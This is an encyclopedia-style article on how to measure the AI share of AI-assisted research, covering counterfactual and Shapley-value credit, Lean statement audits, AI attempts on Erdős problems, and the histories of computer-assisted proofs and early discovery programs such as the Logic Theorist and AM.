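# Measuring how much of AI-assisted research the AI contributes

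## What it means to contribute to a research result

In AI-assisted research, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems both do part of the work. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text and can write, calculate, search the literature and run code. A mathematician may publish a theorem whose central argument came from such a model, and a biologist may publish an analysis for which a model wrote every line of code. In such cases it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the AI. The answer matters for deciding who should be named as an author and judging how much research AI systems could do with less human help. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because other people can check a proof line by line.

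A contribution here means what a participant, human or AI, added to a result. It often differs from credit, which is the recognition a community gives for the result through authorship, prizes, priority or citation.

A single percentage for the AI's contribution has no stable meaning. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, surveyed AI-assisted results in information theory and advise against using one, because hours spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality can all give very different answers. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced who had shaped the goals of the work in 638 logs of people collaborating with language models, and their figures also depended on what was counted. The models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping overall, but for substantially more of the detailed, concrete requirements.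 When participants were shown an analysis of this kind, their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale, so people's recollections of their own AI-assisted work are weak evidence.

### The stages of research

One way to be more precise is to divide research into stages: choosing a problem, stating it clearly enough to work on, finding the key idea, doing the work it calls for (such as a long calculation, an experiment, or the detailed steps of a proof), checking the outcome, and explaining it to others.

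Suppose an epidemiologist notices that asthma admissions in her city fall every August. She suspects this is because there is less school-run traffic, and narrows the question to whether admissions fall further near schools than elsewhere. An AI system then cleans twelve years of hospital records, writes the code and fits the statistical models. The AI did nearly all of the execution, so its share might be nine-tenths if measured by hours of labour, but it would be zero if measured by ideas, because the epidemiologist chose the problem and found the key idea herself.

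Published schemes divide up research differently. Tian and Narayanan use four stages: formulation, solution, verification and articulation. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, takes the problem as given and lists proof generation, verification, exposition, publication and acceptance, and lastly "canonicalization", in which a result enters the textbooks in its best form. Much of this is digestion, which means turning a correct proof into something people can read, explain and build on. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give more weight to the beginning. Their criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery include proposing new theorems and definitions, selecting the few that are interesting, and giving reasons for the selection. A system that only answers the questions people give it would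 meet none of these criteria, however hard the questions.

Humans had formulated the problem in all 24 results that Tian and Narayanan classified. Many of these results settle named conjectures, which people had posed long before any AI took part, so the finding was almost inevitable and provides little evidence about whether AI systems could choose good problems.

The middle stages vary much more. In one of the surveyed cases, three mathematicians reduced an inequality about noisy communication channels to a simpler one in three real numbers, and OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the proof of the simpler inequality. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a project in which the roles were reversed. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, gave two mathematicians a high-level plan for a proof about systems of interacting particles. They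 turned it into a rigorous argument, in places keeping only the AI's statements and proving them independently.

### Five separate questions

A headline that an AI has solved an open problem can run together five questions:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Is it new?
3. How autonomous was the AI, meaning how far did it work without human decisions or ideas during the run that produced the result?
4. What would have happened without it?
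5. Who should get the credit?

An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how much a count of AI contributions can depend on the standard used. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, an AI agent, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database then listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and human graders could determine whether 200 of them were correct. Of these 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 solved a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial.

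Most of the 13 were not new either. In five cases the agent had found an existing solution in the literature. In four more it produced its own solution, and the graders later found an earlier one. One of those four earlier solutions was a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that it settled a question of Erdős. As far as the team could tell, the agent was the first to solve the remaining four problems, wholly or in part. It had worked in much the same way on all 13, so a reader can't judge a result's novelty from how autonomously the agent worked. The team also could not fully establish where the ideas in the rediscovered solutions came from. There was no copying in the agent's logs, but the model might have absorbed the published argument during training. AI systems have become much stronger since, but a reader still has to ask whether an answer fits the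 question and whether someone had it before.

AI autonomy also varies between proofs of the same theorem. In September 2026, three groups posted separate proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns which one-bit summary of a random string reveals the most about a noisy copy of that string. Tian and Narayanan report that one group formulated the approach itself and used ChatGPT to develop the proofs, another worked in sustained collaboration with Google's Gemini, and the third gave high-level direction and feedback while AI systems produced the proof and its detailed derivations. Such direction is a form of steering, which means human choices during the AI's work that change its course, such as hints, corrections and selection among outputs. A later section compares several scales for grading autonomy.

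Credit depends on norms as well as on who did what. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems. Feng and colleagues follow the same rule because, they argue, an author is responsible for everything in a paper, including its attributions, and only a person can take that responsibility. One paper they describe, on constants called eigenweights, has a human author even though AI produced all of its mathematical content. On this view, it is consistent that the AI received no formal credit despite the size of its contribution.

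### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, software can settle much of the question of correctness. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, each mathematical statement is a "type" and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A small component called the kernel checks that the expression has that type. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use, no matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, and an unfinished proof shows up in that list as an extra axiom.

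None of this compares the formal statement with the problem that mathematicians had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Someone therefore has to do a statement audit, which means reading the formal statement and every definition it relies on to check that it says the same as the original problem.

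The errors can be small and hard to see. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and division by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. If a statement's hypotheses contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them and the proof is worthless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports both kinds of error in collections of problems that AI developers use to test their systems, along with a linear algebra exercise missing its requirement that the space be finite-dimensional and a problem missing its second half. Automatic checks of about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection, raised 4,833 warnings, and a machine could certify the defect for 398 of these. Errors of meaning, such as the missing second half, mostly need a human reader to find them.

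An audit can also improve the original question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements led by Google DeepMind, reports 291 corrected mismatches between formal and intended statements. Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published wording lacked several necessary conditions, and the database now has a more careful version. The formal statement of Problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis, but the AI-generated proof happened not to use it, so the result stood.

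The safest practice is to write and vet the formal statement before anyone has a proof, as the maintainers of this collection try to do. A tool called comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly the agreed statement. Otherwise, the audit comes after the proof. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, examined the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the hypothesis out in full to confirm that Lean's theorem matched it. Even a perfect audit answers only one of the five questions, since a formal proof doesn't record who had the idea or whether an older paper contains it.

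### Counterfactual contribution

The question of what would have happened without the AI has a simple formal version. Let V be the value of what a group achieves, on some numerical scale. The AI's counterfactual contribution is

V(human and AI) − V(human alone).

The human's counterfactual contribution is V(human and AI) − V(AI alone). If the epidemiologist would have finished the same analysis by herself four months later, the AI's counterfactual contribution is the gain from having the answer four months sooner. That gain may be a much smaller share of the result's value than the nine-tenths of the labour that the AI did.

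Counterfactual contributions can add up to more than 100%, so they can't be treated as shares of a result. Suppose a mathematician reduces an old problem to an inequality that she cannot prove. An AI system can prove the inequality but, given only the original problem, never finds the reduction. If the theorem has a value of 100 and failure has a value of 0, the AI's counterfactual contribution is 100 − 0 = 100, or 100% of the value, because there is no theorem without it. There is no theorem without the mathematician either, so her contribution is also 100%, and the two add up to 200%.

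Both figures correctly describe what the theorem would lose if one party had been missing, but they are not shares of a whole. Even if there would be no theorem without the AI, it does not follow that the AI did all the work, or even most of it.

Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the whole result. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had been absent, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero. The Courtade–Kumar proofs are a recent example. If any one of the three groups had been absent, the conjecture would still have been proved within the month. But all three groups used AI, so the outcome might have been very different without it.

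### Dividing the value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide a total among participants so that their shares always add up to that total. If the participants join a project one at a time, the value each one adds depends on who is already there. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that added value over all possible orders of joining.

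With one human and one AI there are only two orders. In the example above, if the mathematician comes first she adds 0 and the AI then adds 100. If the AI comes first it adds 0 and she adds 100. Each averages (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, an even split. For two participants the AI's share simplifies to

½ × [V(human and AI) + V(AI alone) − V(human alone)].

Suppose instead that the mathematician alone could have proved a weaker theorem worth 60, while the AI alone would still have achieved nothing. The AI adds 0 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20 and hers is 80. The table gives this case and others, all with a joint value of 100.

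| V(human alone) | V(AI alone) | AI's counterfactual contribution | Human's counterfactual contribution | AI's Shapley value | Human's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the three middle rows, the AI's counterfactual contribution stays at 40 while its Shapley value rises from 20 to 70, because only the Shapley value accounts for what the AI could do alone. The top and bottom rows show a weakness of the Shapley value, which gives the same even split whether both parties were indispensable or either would have sufficed. Someone deciding whether to pay for the AI would want to know which case applied.

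For n participants the calculation runs over every group S that leaves out participant i:

share of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here |S| is the size of the group, and the first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four assumptions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) set out for intellectual work in *It Pays to Brag?*. First, the shares add up to the total value. Second, participants who add the same to every group get the same share. Third, a participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Fourth, each participant's share for two results taken together is the sum of their shares for each. They regard the fourth as the hardest to defend, since results may depend on one another. They also assume that an extra participant never lowers the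 value, which may not hold if a researcher loses a month to a plausible but false AI-generated lemma.

The formula's result also depends on who is counted as a participant. If the mathematician used two AI models and the theorem needed both, counting them as one participant gives AI half the credit, and counting them separately gives it two-thirds. Adding the engineer who built the software around the models as a fourth participant brings AI's share back to half. Sempere works through a similar case, in which a charity's reminders raise vaccination rates in a state where the government provides the vaccines. For the same reminders, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinated people if the government counts as one participant and about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

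Rules for assigning credit can also create bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a researcher who can reach a result in two ways. If she does everything herself, the outcome is poor, worth 5, say. If she uses someone else's work, the outcome is worth 100, but she adds nothing to it. Any rule that meets their fairness conditions gives her 5 for the first and 0 for the second, so she gets more credit by choosing the worse outcome. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, warns that mathematicians may similarly keep their best questions for unaided work, or not disclose AI help, for fear of losing professional credit for the result.

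### Why the values are rarely known

Both measures depend on values that researchers seldom observe. A finished project gives only V(human and AI). V(human alone) is what would have happened without the AI, and the mathematician can't supply it by trying again, because she has now seen the proof. V(AI alone) may be easier to estimate, because anyone with access can rerun the model without human help, but once the solution is public, a newer model's training data may include it.

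"Without the AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean with no AI at all or with a different one. Feng and colleagues took the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had succeeded on and gave them to Gemini Deep Think, another Google system, which used the same underlying model and about twice the computing power per problem. Deep Think solved eight, so Aletheia's counterfactual contribution relative to that system is five problems. Its contribution relative to unaided mathematicians is unknown. The problems may not have been very difficult, since the team concluded that many of the open problems had remained unsolved because they were obscure.

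Published accounts are unreliable evidence of how much the AI contributed. Tao points out that developers announce successes and leave out failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much human support the system had. Some researchers may hide AI help to protect their credit, while others, as Feng and colleagues observe, overstate it because a story about AI brings publicity. Controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI can estimate its average effect over many tasks, but showing that AI speeds up tasks does not establish that it speeds up research.

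## Computer-assisted proofs from the four colour theorem to the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians argued about what a machine had added to a proof long before language models existed. Much of the argument concerned the four colour theorem (1976), the Robbins problem (1996) and the Kepler conjecture (1998). Most of the doubts were about whether anyone could check the machine's work, and most of the credit went to the people who had designed the computation. The Kepler conjecture fits this pattern well, but the other two results fit it only partly.

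### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Mathematicians eventually proved the theorem by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and studying the smallest of them. Wilson (2016) explains the two ideas behind this strategy in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

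A reducible configuration is a group of neighbouring countries to which any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended, if necessary after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needs five colours can't contain such a group, because removing it would leave a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours, and that colouring could be extended to the whole map. An unavoidable set is a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no smallest counterexample exists, so the theorem is true.

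Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who took up the problem around 1935, supplied much of the method. He came to believe that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed, with perhaps ten thousand members, none of them especially large. To find unavoidable sets, he invented a technique called discharging. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. The technique then moves charge between countries by rules that keep the total at 12. Some country must therefore end up with a positive charge, and the arrangements that can cause this form an unavoidable set.

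For example, suppose that every country has at least five neighbours and that no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours. The pentagons drop to 0 and the hexagons stay at 0. A heptagon would need at least six neighbouring pentagons to rise above 0, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Larger countries start lower and stay negative. No country is positive, which contradicts the total of 12, so every map must contain a country with fewer than five neighbours, two pentagons that touch, or a pentagon that touches a hexagon.

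Testing whether a configuration is reducible is routine but long, because it means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291. By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, was running these tests on a computer. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a laboratory's computer centre, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed the test, but a 26-hour computer run showed that it was not reducible.

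Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel began working together at the University of Illinois in 1972. Other researchers were collecting reducible configurations in the hope of assembling an unavoidable set from them, but Haken and Appel aimed for the unavoidable set first, keeping out configurations with features that Heesch had identified as obstacles to reducibility. A program carried out trial dischargings, and every two weeks or so they changed the rules or the program based on its output. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, thinks their great achievement was believing that this approach would work, more than the proof itself. Two years before they finished, the graph theorist Bill Tutte had written that the method seemed extremely unlikely to succeed.

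In late 1975 the program ran into trouble, and Appel and Haken did the final discharging by hand. The discharging procedure had 487 rules and required them to examine about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, and the project used about 1,200 hours of computer time. John Koch, a graduate student, devised an efficient test for configurations with rings of 11 countries, and Appel extended the test to rings of up to 14.

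Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, describe the computer as only confirming a lemma within a strategy that people had devised. That is true of the printed proof, but it omits the years of trial runs. Appel and Haken recalled that the program combined the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own, and that in some respects it had "surpassed its creators". They wrote the final rules, but they had learned what good rules looked like partly from the machine's output. The printed proof therefore probably understates the computer's contribution, though a recollection can't establish by how much.

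The counterfactual contributions are easier to estimate. This kind of proof required a computer, since any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include at least one with a ring of 12 or more. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one difficult configuration by hand would take a person about five years of full-time work. They received the credit, but without them the proof might have come only months later. Frank Allaire, at the University of Waterloo, expected to finish his own proof within a few months, and Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, was perhaps a year away.

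### Proof or experiment

When Haken presented the proof of the four colour theorem at a large meeting in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely. Wilson quotes a report that mathematician after mathematician was uneasy about relying on more than 1,000 hours of computing, and many hoped for a much shorter proof.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this unease into an argument. He held that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalizable in principle, and surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it. Nobody can survey the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians accept them because they trust the program and the machine, and that trust rests on empirical grounds, like a physicist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four colour theorem partly through a kind of experiment, and that accepting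 it means changing the concept of proof.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can verify. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form and is more respectable only because people have good evidence, again empirical, that computers are reliable.

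Several replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller denied that surveyability is part of what a proof is. He argued that people survey a proof to check whether it is correct, and that a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that the reliance on experience was new, because a mathematician who uses a long hand calculation also has to trust that whoever did it made no mistake. Swart (1980), who had worked on the four colour problem, argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori (independent of experience), no matter how people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which concedes something to Tymoczko.

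The dispute is over whether a proof is a sequence of logical steps or whatever entitles people to believe a theorem. On the first view, the computer merely carried out part of a very long but ordinary proof. On the second, Tymoczko was right that experience plays a part, but the same is true of any hand-checked proof that is too long for one reader. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that applying it properly removes some of the supposed problems.

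### From the 1976 proof to a formal one

The people who tried to check the proof were often more worried about the part done by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working, found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical, and corrected all but 50 herself. Allaire, who had been competing to prove the theorem first, refereed the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer in France went through the discharging step by step with Appel. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, the journal's editors also required an independent program to check the computer's results. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, noticed an error that took Haken two weeks to repair. Nobody found a serious flaw, but the discharging never received a complete independent check.

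In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through the 1976 proof, gave up after a week, and decided it would be more instructive to find their own. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994, revised 1997) uses the same general approach but needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The four mathematicians used a computer for both halves of the argument because they considered it more reliable than people at checking long and complicated cases. Their main worry about the 1976 proof had been the discharging, which was checked by hand, so mathematicians' doubts about that proof were not only about the computer.

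Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2004 with the proof assistant Coq, which checked about 60,000 lines. He first had to define "map" and "four-colourable" in Coq's language, and a reader still has to confirm that those definitions mean what they should. Gonthier formalized the approach of Robertson and his colleagues, so his work established the theorem but did not certify Appel and Haken's published argument. The formal proof greatly reduces what people have to trust, because one general-purpose checker replaces a collection of special programs and hundreds of pages of cases. The empirical element that Tymoczko pointed to remains, since Coq runs on a physical machine.

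### The Robbins problem

A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to generate all of these laws. Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third, with x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a simpler equation could take its place:

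n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Neither man could derive Huntington's equation from Robbins's, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem without solving it.

Steve Winker learned of the Robbins problem in 1979. Larry Wos, of Argonne National Laboratory, suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force an algebra obeying Robbins's equation to be Boolean. Winker found some very weak ones. One was that the algebra contains at least one pair of elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). In ordinary logic every element C has such a partner, since D can equal C, but nobody knew whether Robbins's equation guaranteed a single pair. Winker's theorem reduced the problem from deriving Huntington's equation for every x and y to showing that one such pair always exists.

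William McCune's program EQP did this on 10 October 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) explains that the program started from Robbins's equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), then derived consequences until it reached a contradiction. The run took about eight days. Dean and Naibo report that the program attempted 2,612,977 term rewrites, which yielded 49,548 equations. The finished proof was about fifteen lines long.

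The lemma cannot be credited simply to a human and the proof simply to a machine. Dean and Naibo describe Winker's proof as free of computer assistance, but McCune, who worked in the same field at Argonne, writes that Winker had used "insight from theorem prover searches". Programs later also proved that Winker's conditions were sufficient. The page accompanying McCune's journal paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, includes a direct derivation of Huntington's equation, from the same search that established one of the conditions. A program could therefore have solved the problem without Winker's theorems, although they had given McCune his target.

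McCune also steered the search. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes him as writing that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He made many runs, studied the output and adjusted the settings. According to Dean and Naibo, the unsuccessful runs went on for weeks.

The New York Times reported the result on its front page on 10 December 1996, under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". The story described a proof that "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". The forum post *breakthrough in AI* quotes the story's account of the run, in which McCune gave EQP the conjecture on 2 October and the computer "spewed out a proof" eight days later. The quoted passage omits Winker's theorems and the weeks of adjustment. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections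 and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* disputed the claim that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures, but did not mention either omission.

Hardly anyone doubted that EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was correct. Beeson attributes this to the proof being only fifteen lines long, so people could check it themselves. McCune nevertheless used it to guide another prover, Otter, to a fully detailed version, which he then checked with a very simple program. *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Doty, 2010) later formalized the argument from a written exposition. The limited discussion was about whether the machine had been creative and whether mathematicians had ever given the problem their best effort.

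### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid of cannonballs, in which the balls fill about 74% of space. László Fejes Tóth set out the first detailed strategy for a proof in 1953 and was also the first to suggest using a computer. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, outlines the argument. The proof first divides space into cells so that the conjecture reduces to a statement about one ball and its immediate neighbours. The pattern of neighbours forms a graph, meaning a network of points and lines, and any counterexample would produce a graph with a long list of special properties. One program lists every such graph. A second shows, by solving large systems of linear constraints, that no real arrangement of balls matches any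 of them. A third proves the nonlinear inequalities that the rest of the proof depends on (about a thousand in the later version). It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value, and it splits the domain into smaller boxes wherever the ranges are too wide to prove the inequality. Hales and Ferguson each wrote a version of this program and compared the results to find bugs.

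Twelve referees reviewed the proof for years until they were exhausted and quit. Science reported in early 2005 that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not vouch for all the computer calculations, and that the paper would carry a disclaimer. According to Hales, when the editors of the Annals of Mathematics published the paper, they issued a general policy that referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line but would examine how its authors had guarded against errors. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson had submitted it.

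By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to bypass referees by producing a formal proof. He announced it in January 2003, and a large international team finished it in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. The formal proof is roughly half a million lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, while the nonlinear inequalities take about 5,000 processor-hours.

The team took care to make the final statement easy to audit. It takes a packing V, which is a set of ball centres at least 2 apart, so that each ball has radius 1. For every such V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

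number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

The first term is the number of balls that a large sphere of radius r would hold at Kepler's density, π/√18 ≈ 0.74. The second allows for irregularities near the sphere's surface, and its share of the total approaches zero as r grows. This version of the theorem needs no formal theory of volume or density, so a reader has fewer definitions to check.

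Formalization changed the proof as well as checking it. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. The inequalities in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998. Flyspeck therefore removed the doubt about the theorem, but did not establish whether the 1998 calculations, which the referees had been unable to verify, were correct.

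*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) gave a complete proof within a single proof assistant as the project's ultimate aim, but the formal proof uses two. The team checked the list of graphs in Isabelle and nearly everything else in HOL Light. Someone translated the statement of the graph result by hand into HOL Light, where it is an unproved assumption. Hales calls this translation the project's weakest link. Several groups have rerun all the parts, but a rerun can't reveal a mistranslation, so trust in the proof still depends partly on people reading the translation correctly.

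### Credit for designing the computation

The papers on all three results list only people as authors. Who got the credit depended partly on who had completed the work. Wilson describes the four colour method as essentially Heesch's, and Appel and Haken's two-page announcement, *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976), cites Heesch's book. Heesch was nevertheless distressed that others had finished first. Koch is a co-author of the second half of the full proof, and Theorem of the Day, a website of short popular accounts, names him beside Appel and Haken. Robertson and colleagues name only Appel and Haken.

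Ferguson's share in the Kepler proof is also easy to miss. He and Hales developed algorithms for the inequalities, and Ferguson proved the last of them in 1998, yet Dean and Naibo, like many others, refer to the proof as Hales's alone. Hales says that Alexey Solovyev deserves enormous credit for verifying the computer-assisted parts in Flyspeck. Solovyev had to redesign the arithmetic inside HOL Light to make the calculation feasible. This was substantial work, but he did it after the theorem had been proved, so it didn't affect who had proved it.

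The Robbins problem is the strongest case for crediting a program with more than labour. Dean and Naibo regard EQP's method as a refined form of brute-force search, because general settings determined the order of its steps and it used no facts about Boolean algebras. This supports crediting McCune with making the search succeed. But McCune did not know the proof when he started the run, whereas Appel and Haken knew exactly what each of their reducibility tests had to establish. As Beeson observes, people have been reluctant to call the result "EQP's theorem", even though the program found the derivation before any person did.

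## Early discovery programs and the hidden work of their programmers

McCune gave EQP a conjecture and a target. Other programs from the first decades of AI research were supposed to do more of the thinking themselves, and their admirers described them as creative. Critics, historians and sometimes the programmers later traced much of that creativity to people. Most of what people contributed was built-in human knowledge, meaning the facts, rules and ways of representing a problem that people put into a program before it runs.

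### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to imitate human problem solving, and many historians regard it as the first AI program. It proved theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive elementary logic from five axioms. Simon later wrote, in a passage quoted by History of Information, that they used the book largely because he had a copy on his shelf. *Problem-Solving*, Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography, gives another reason. Newell and Simon had started with geometry and chess but found that both depend on perception, which was much harder to simulate.

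One of the program's proofs shows how it worked. To prove "if P implies not-P, then not-P", the program took the axiom "if A or A, then A" and substituted not-P for A, which gives "if not-P or not-P, then not-P". *Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not-P or Q", so the program could replace "not-P or not-P" with "P implies not-P" to complete the proof. It could also work forwards from known theorems or backwards from the goal, and it could reuse each theorem it had proved. Whitehead and Russell had arranged the theorems so that earlier ones help with later ones, and a program that takes them in order benefits from that arrangement.

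*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) separates the hand simulation of Newell and Simon's program from its later computer runs, two stages that popular accounts often merge. Simon told a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a "thinking machine" over Christmas, but it had not yet run on a computer when they presented it at the Dartmouth workshop that summer. They had simulated parts of it by hand, with relatives and students acting as its components. The computer runs in 1957 produced the famous result, proofs of 38 of the first 52 theorems, as well as a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter than the one in *Principia*.

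Simon wrote to Russell about the new proof. Shrager repeats the usual story that Russell was delighted, but Lewis thinks Simon missed the sarcasm in Russell's reply, which praised "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me".

The three men also wrote a short article with the Logic Theorist as a co-author. *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the Journal of Symbolic Logic was evidently unwilling to publish a paper partly written by a machine. Other histories say instead that the journal refused it because a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth publishing. Simon wrote that they had not intended to contribute to symbolic logic. People had chosen the theorems, the axioms and the methods of proof, but nobody seems to have disputed that the program found the proof of 2.85.

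### The isosceles triangle proof

In an isosceles triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, the angles at B and C are equal. Euclid proved this by drawing extra lines, and later textbooks drew a line that divides the triangle in two. A much shorter proof needs no extra lines, because it compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. AB in the first equals AC in the second, AC in the first equals AB in the second, and the angle at A is the same in both. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

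Pappus of Alexandria found this proof in about AD 320, but around 1960 it became known as a computer's discovery. Herbert Gelernter, a physicist at IBM, had written a program that proved geometry theorems, and writers cited the short proof as evidence that computers could be creative. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) opens with a passage by one such writer, who wonders why none of the millions of children taught the conventional proof had found the simpler one. *Pons Asinorum* (ThatsMaths, 2012) reports that at least one child had found it and that the examiner marked it wrong.

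The computer may not have been the first to find the proof, even in the twentieth century. In a 1981 New Yorker interview, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky said he had found it himself by simulating on paper what a machine might do. During the Dartmouth workshop, he wrote down a few general techniques, such as proving two angles equal by finding them in congruent triangles, and then followed them as the machine would. This led him to compare triangle ABC with ACB, and he nearly jumped out of his chair because he had never seen the proof before.

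ThatsMaths, reporting Deakin's research, concludes that people wrongly attributed the proof to a computer. That may go too far, since Minsky's interviewer also reported that Gelernter's program found the same proof once it was working in 1959. But the program grew out of Minsky's exercise on paper, which had so impressed Nathaniel Rochester of IBM that he recruited Gelernter to write a real program. By 1959, people already knew that this approach led to this proof.

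Credit for the paper version is harder to assign. Minsky thought the imaginary machine was original because of its ignorance. A person finds it odd to treat one triangle as two, but a machine with only a few rules about triangles would have no such inhibition. On this view, the rules produced the idea and Minsky merely carried them out. However, a person simulating a program can fill gaps in its rules without noticing, which a computer can't do. Minsky next tried to prove that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors has two equal sides, but neither he nor his imaginary machine could do it.

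### How AM discovered numbers

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis in 1976, defined new mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it could not prove anything. In *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat (1979) explains that AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept had 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and generalizations. Most of these were empty at the start, and AM worked entirely by filling in slots.

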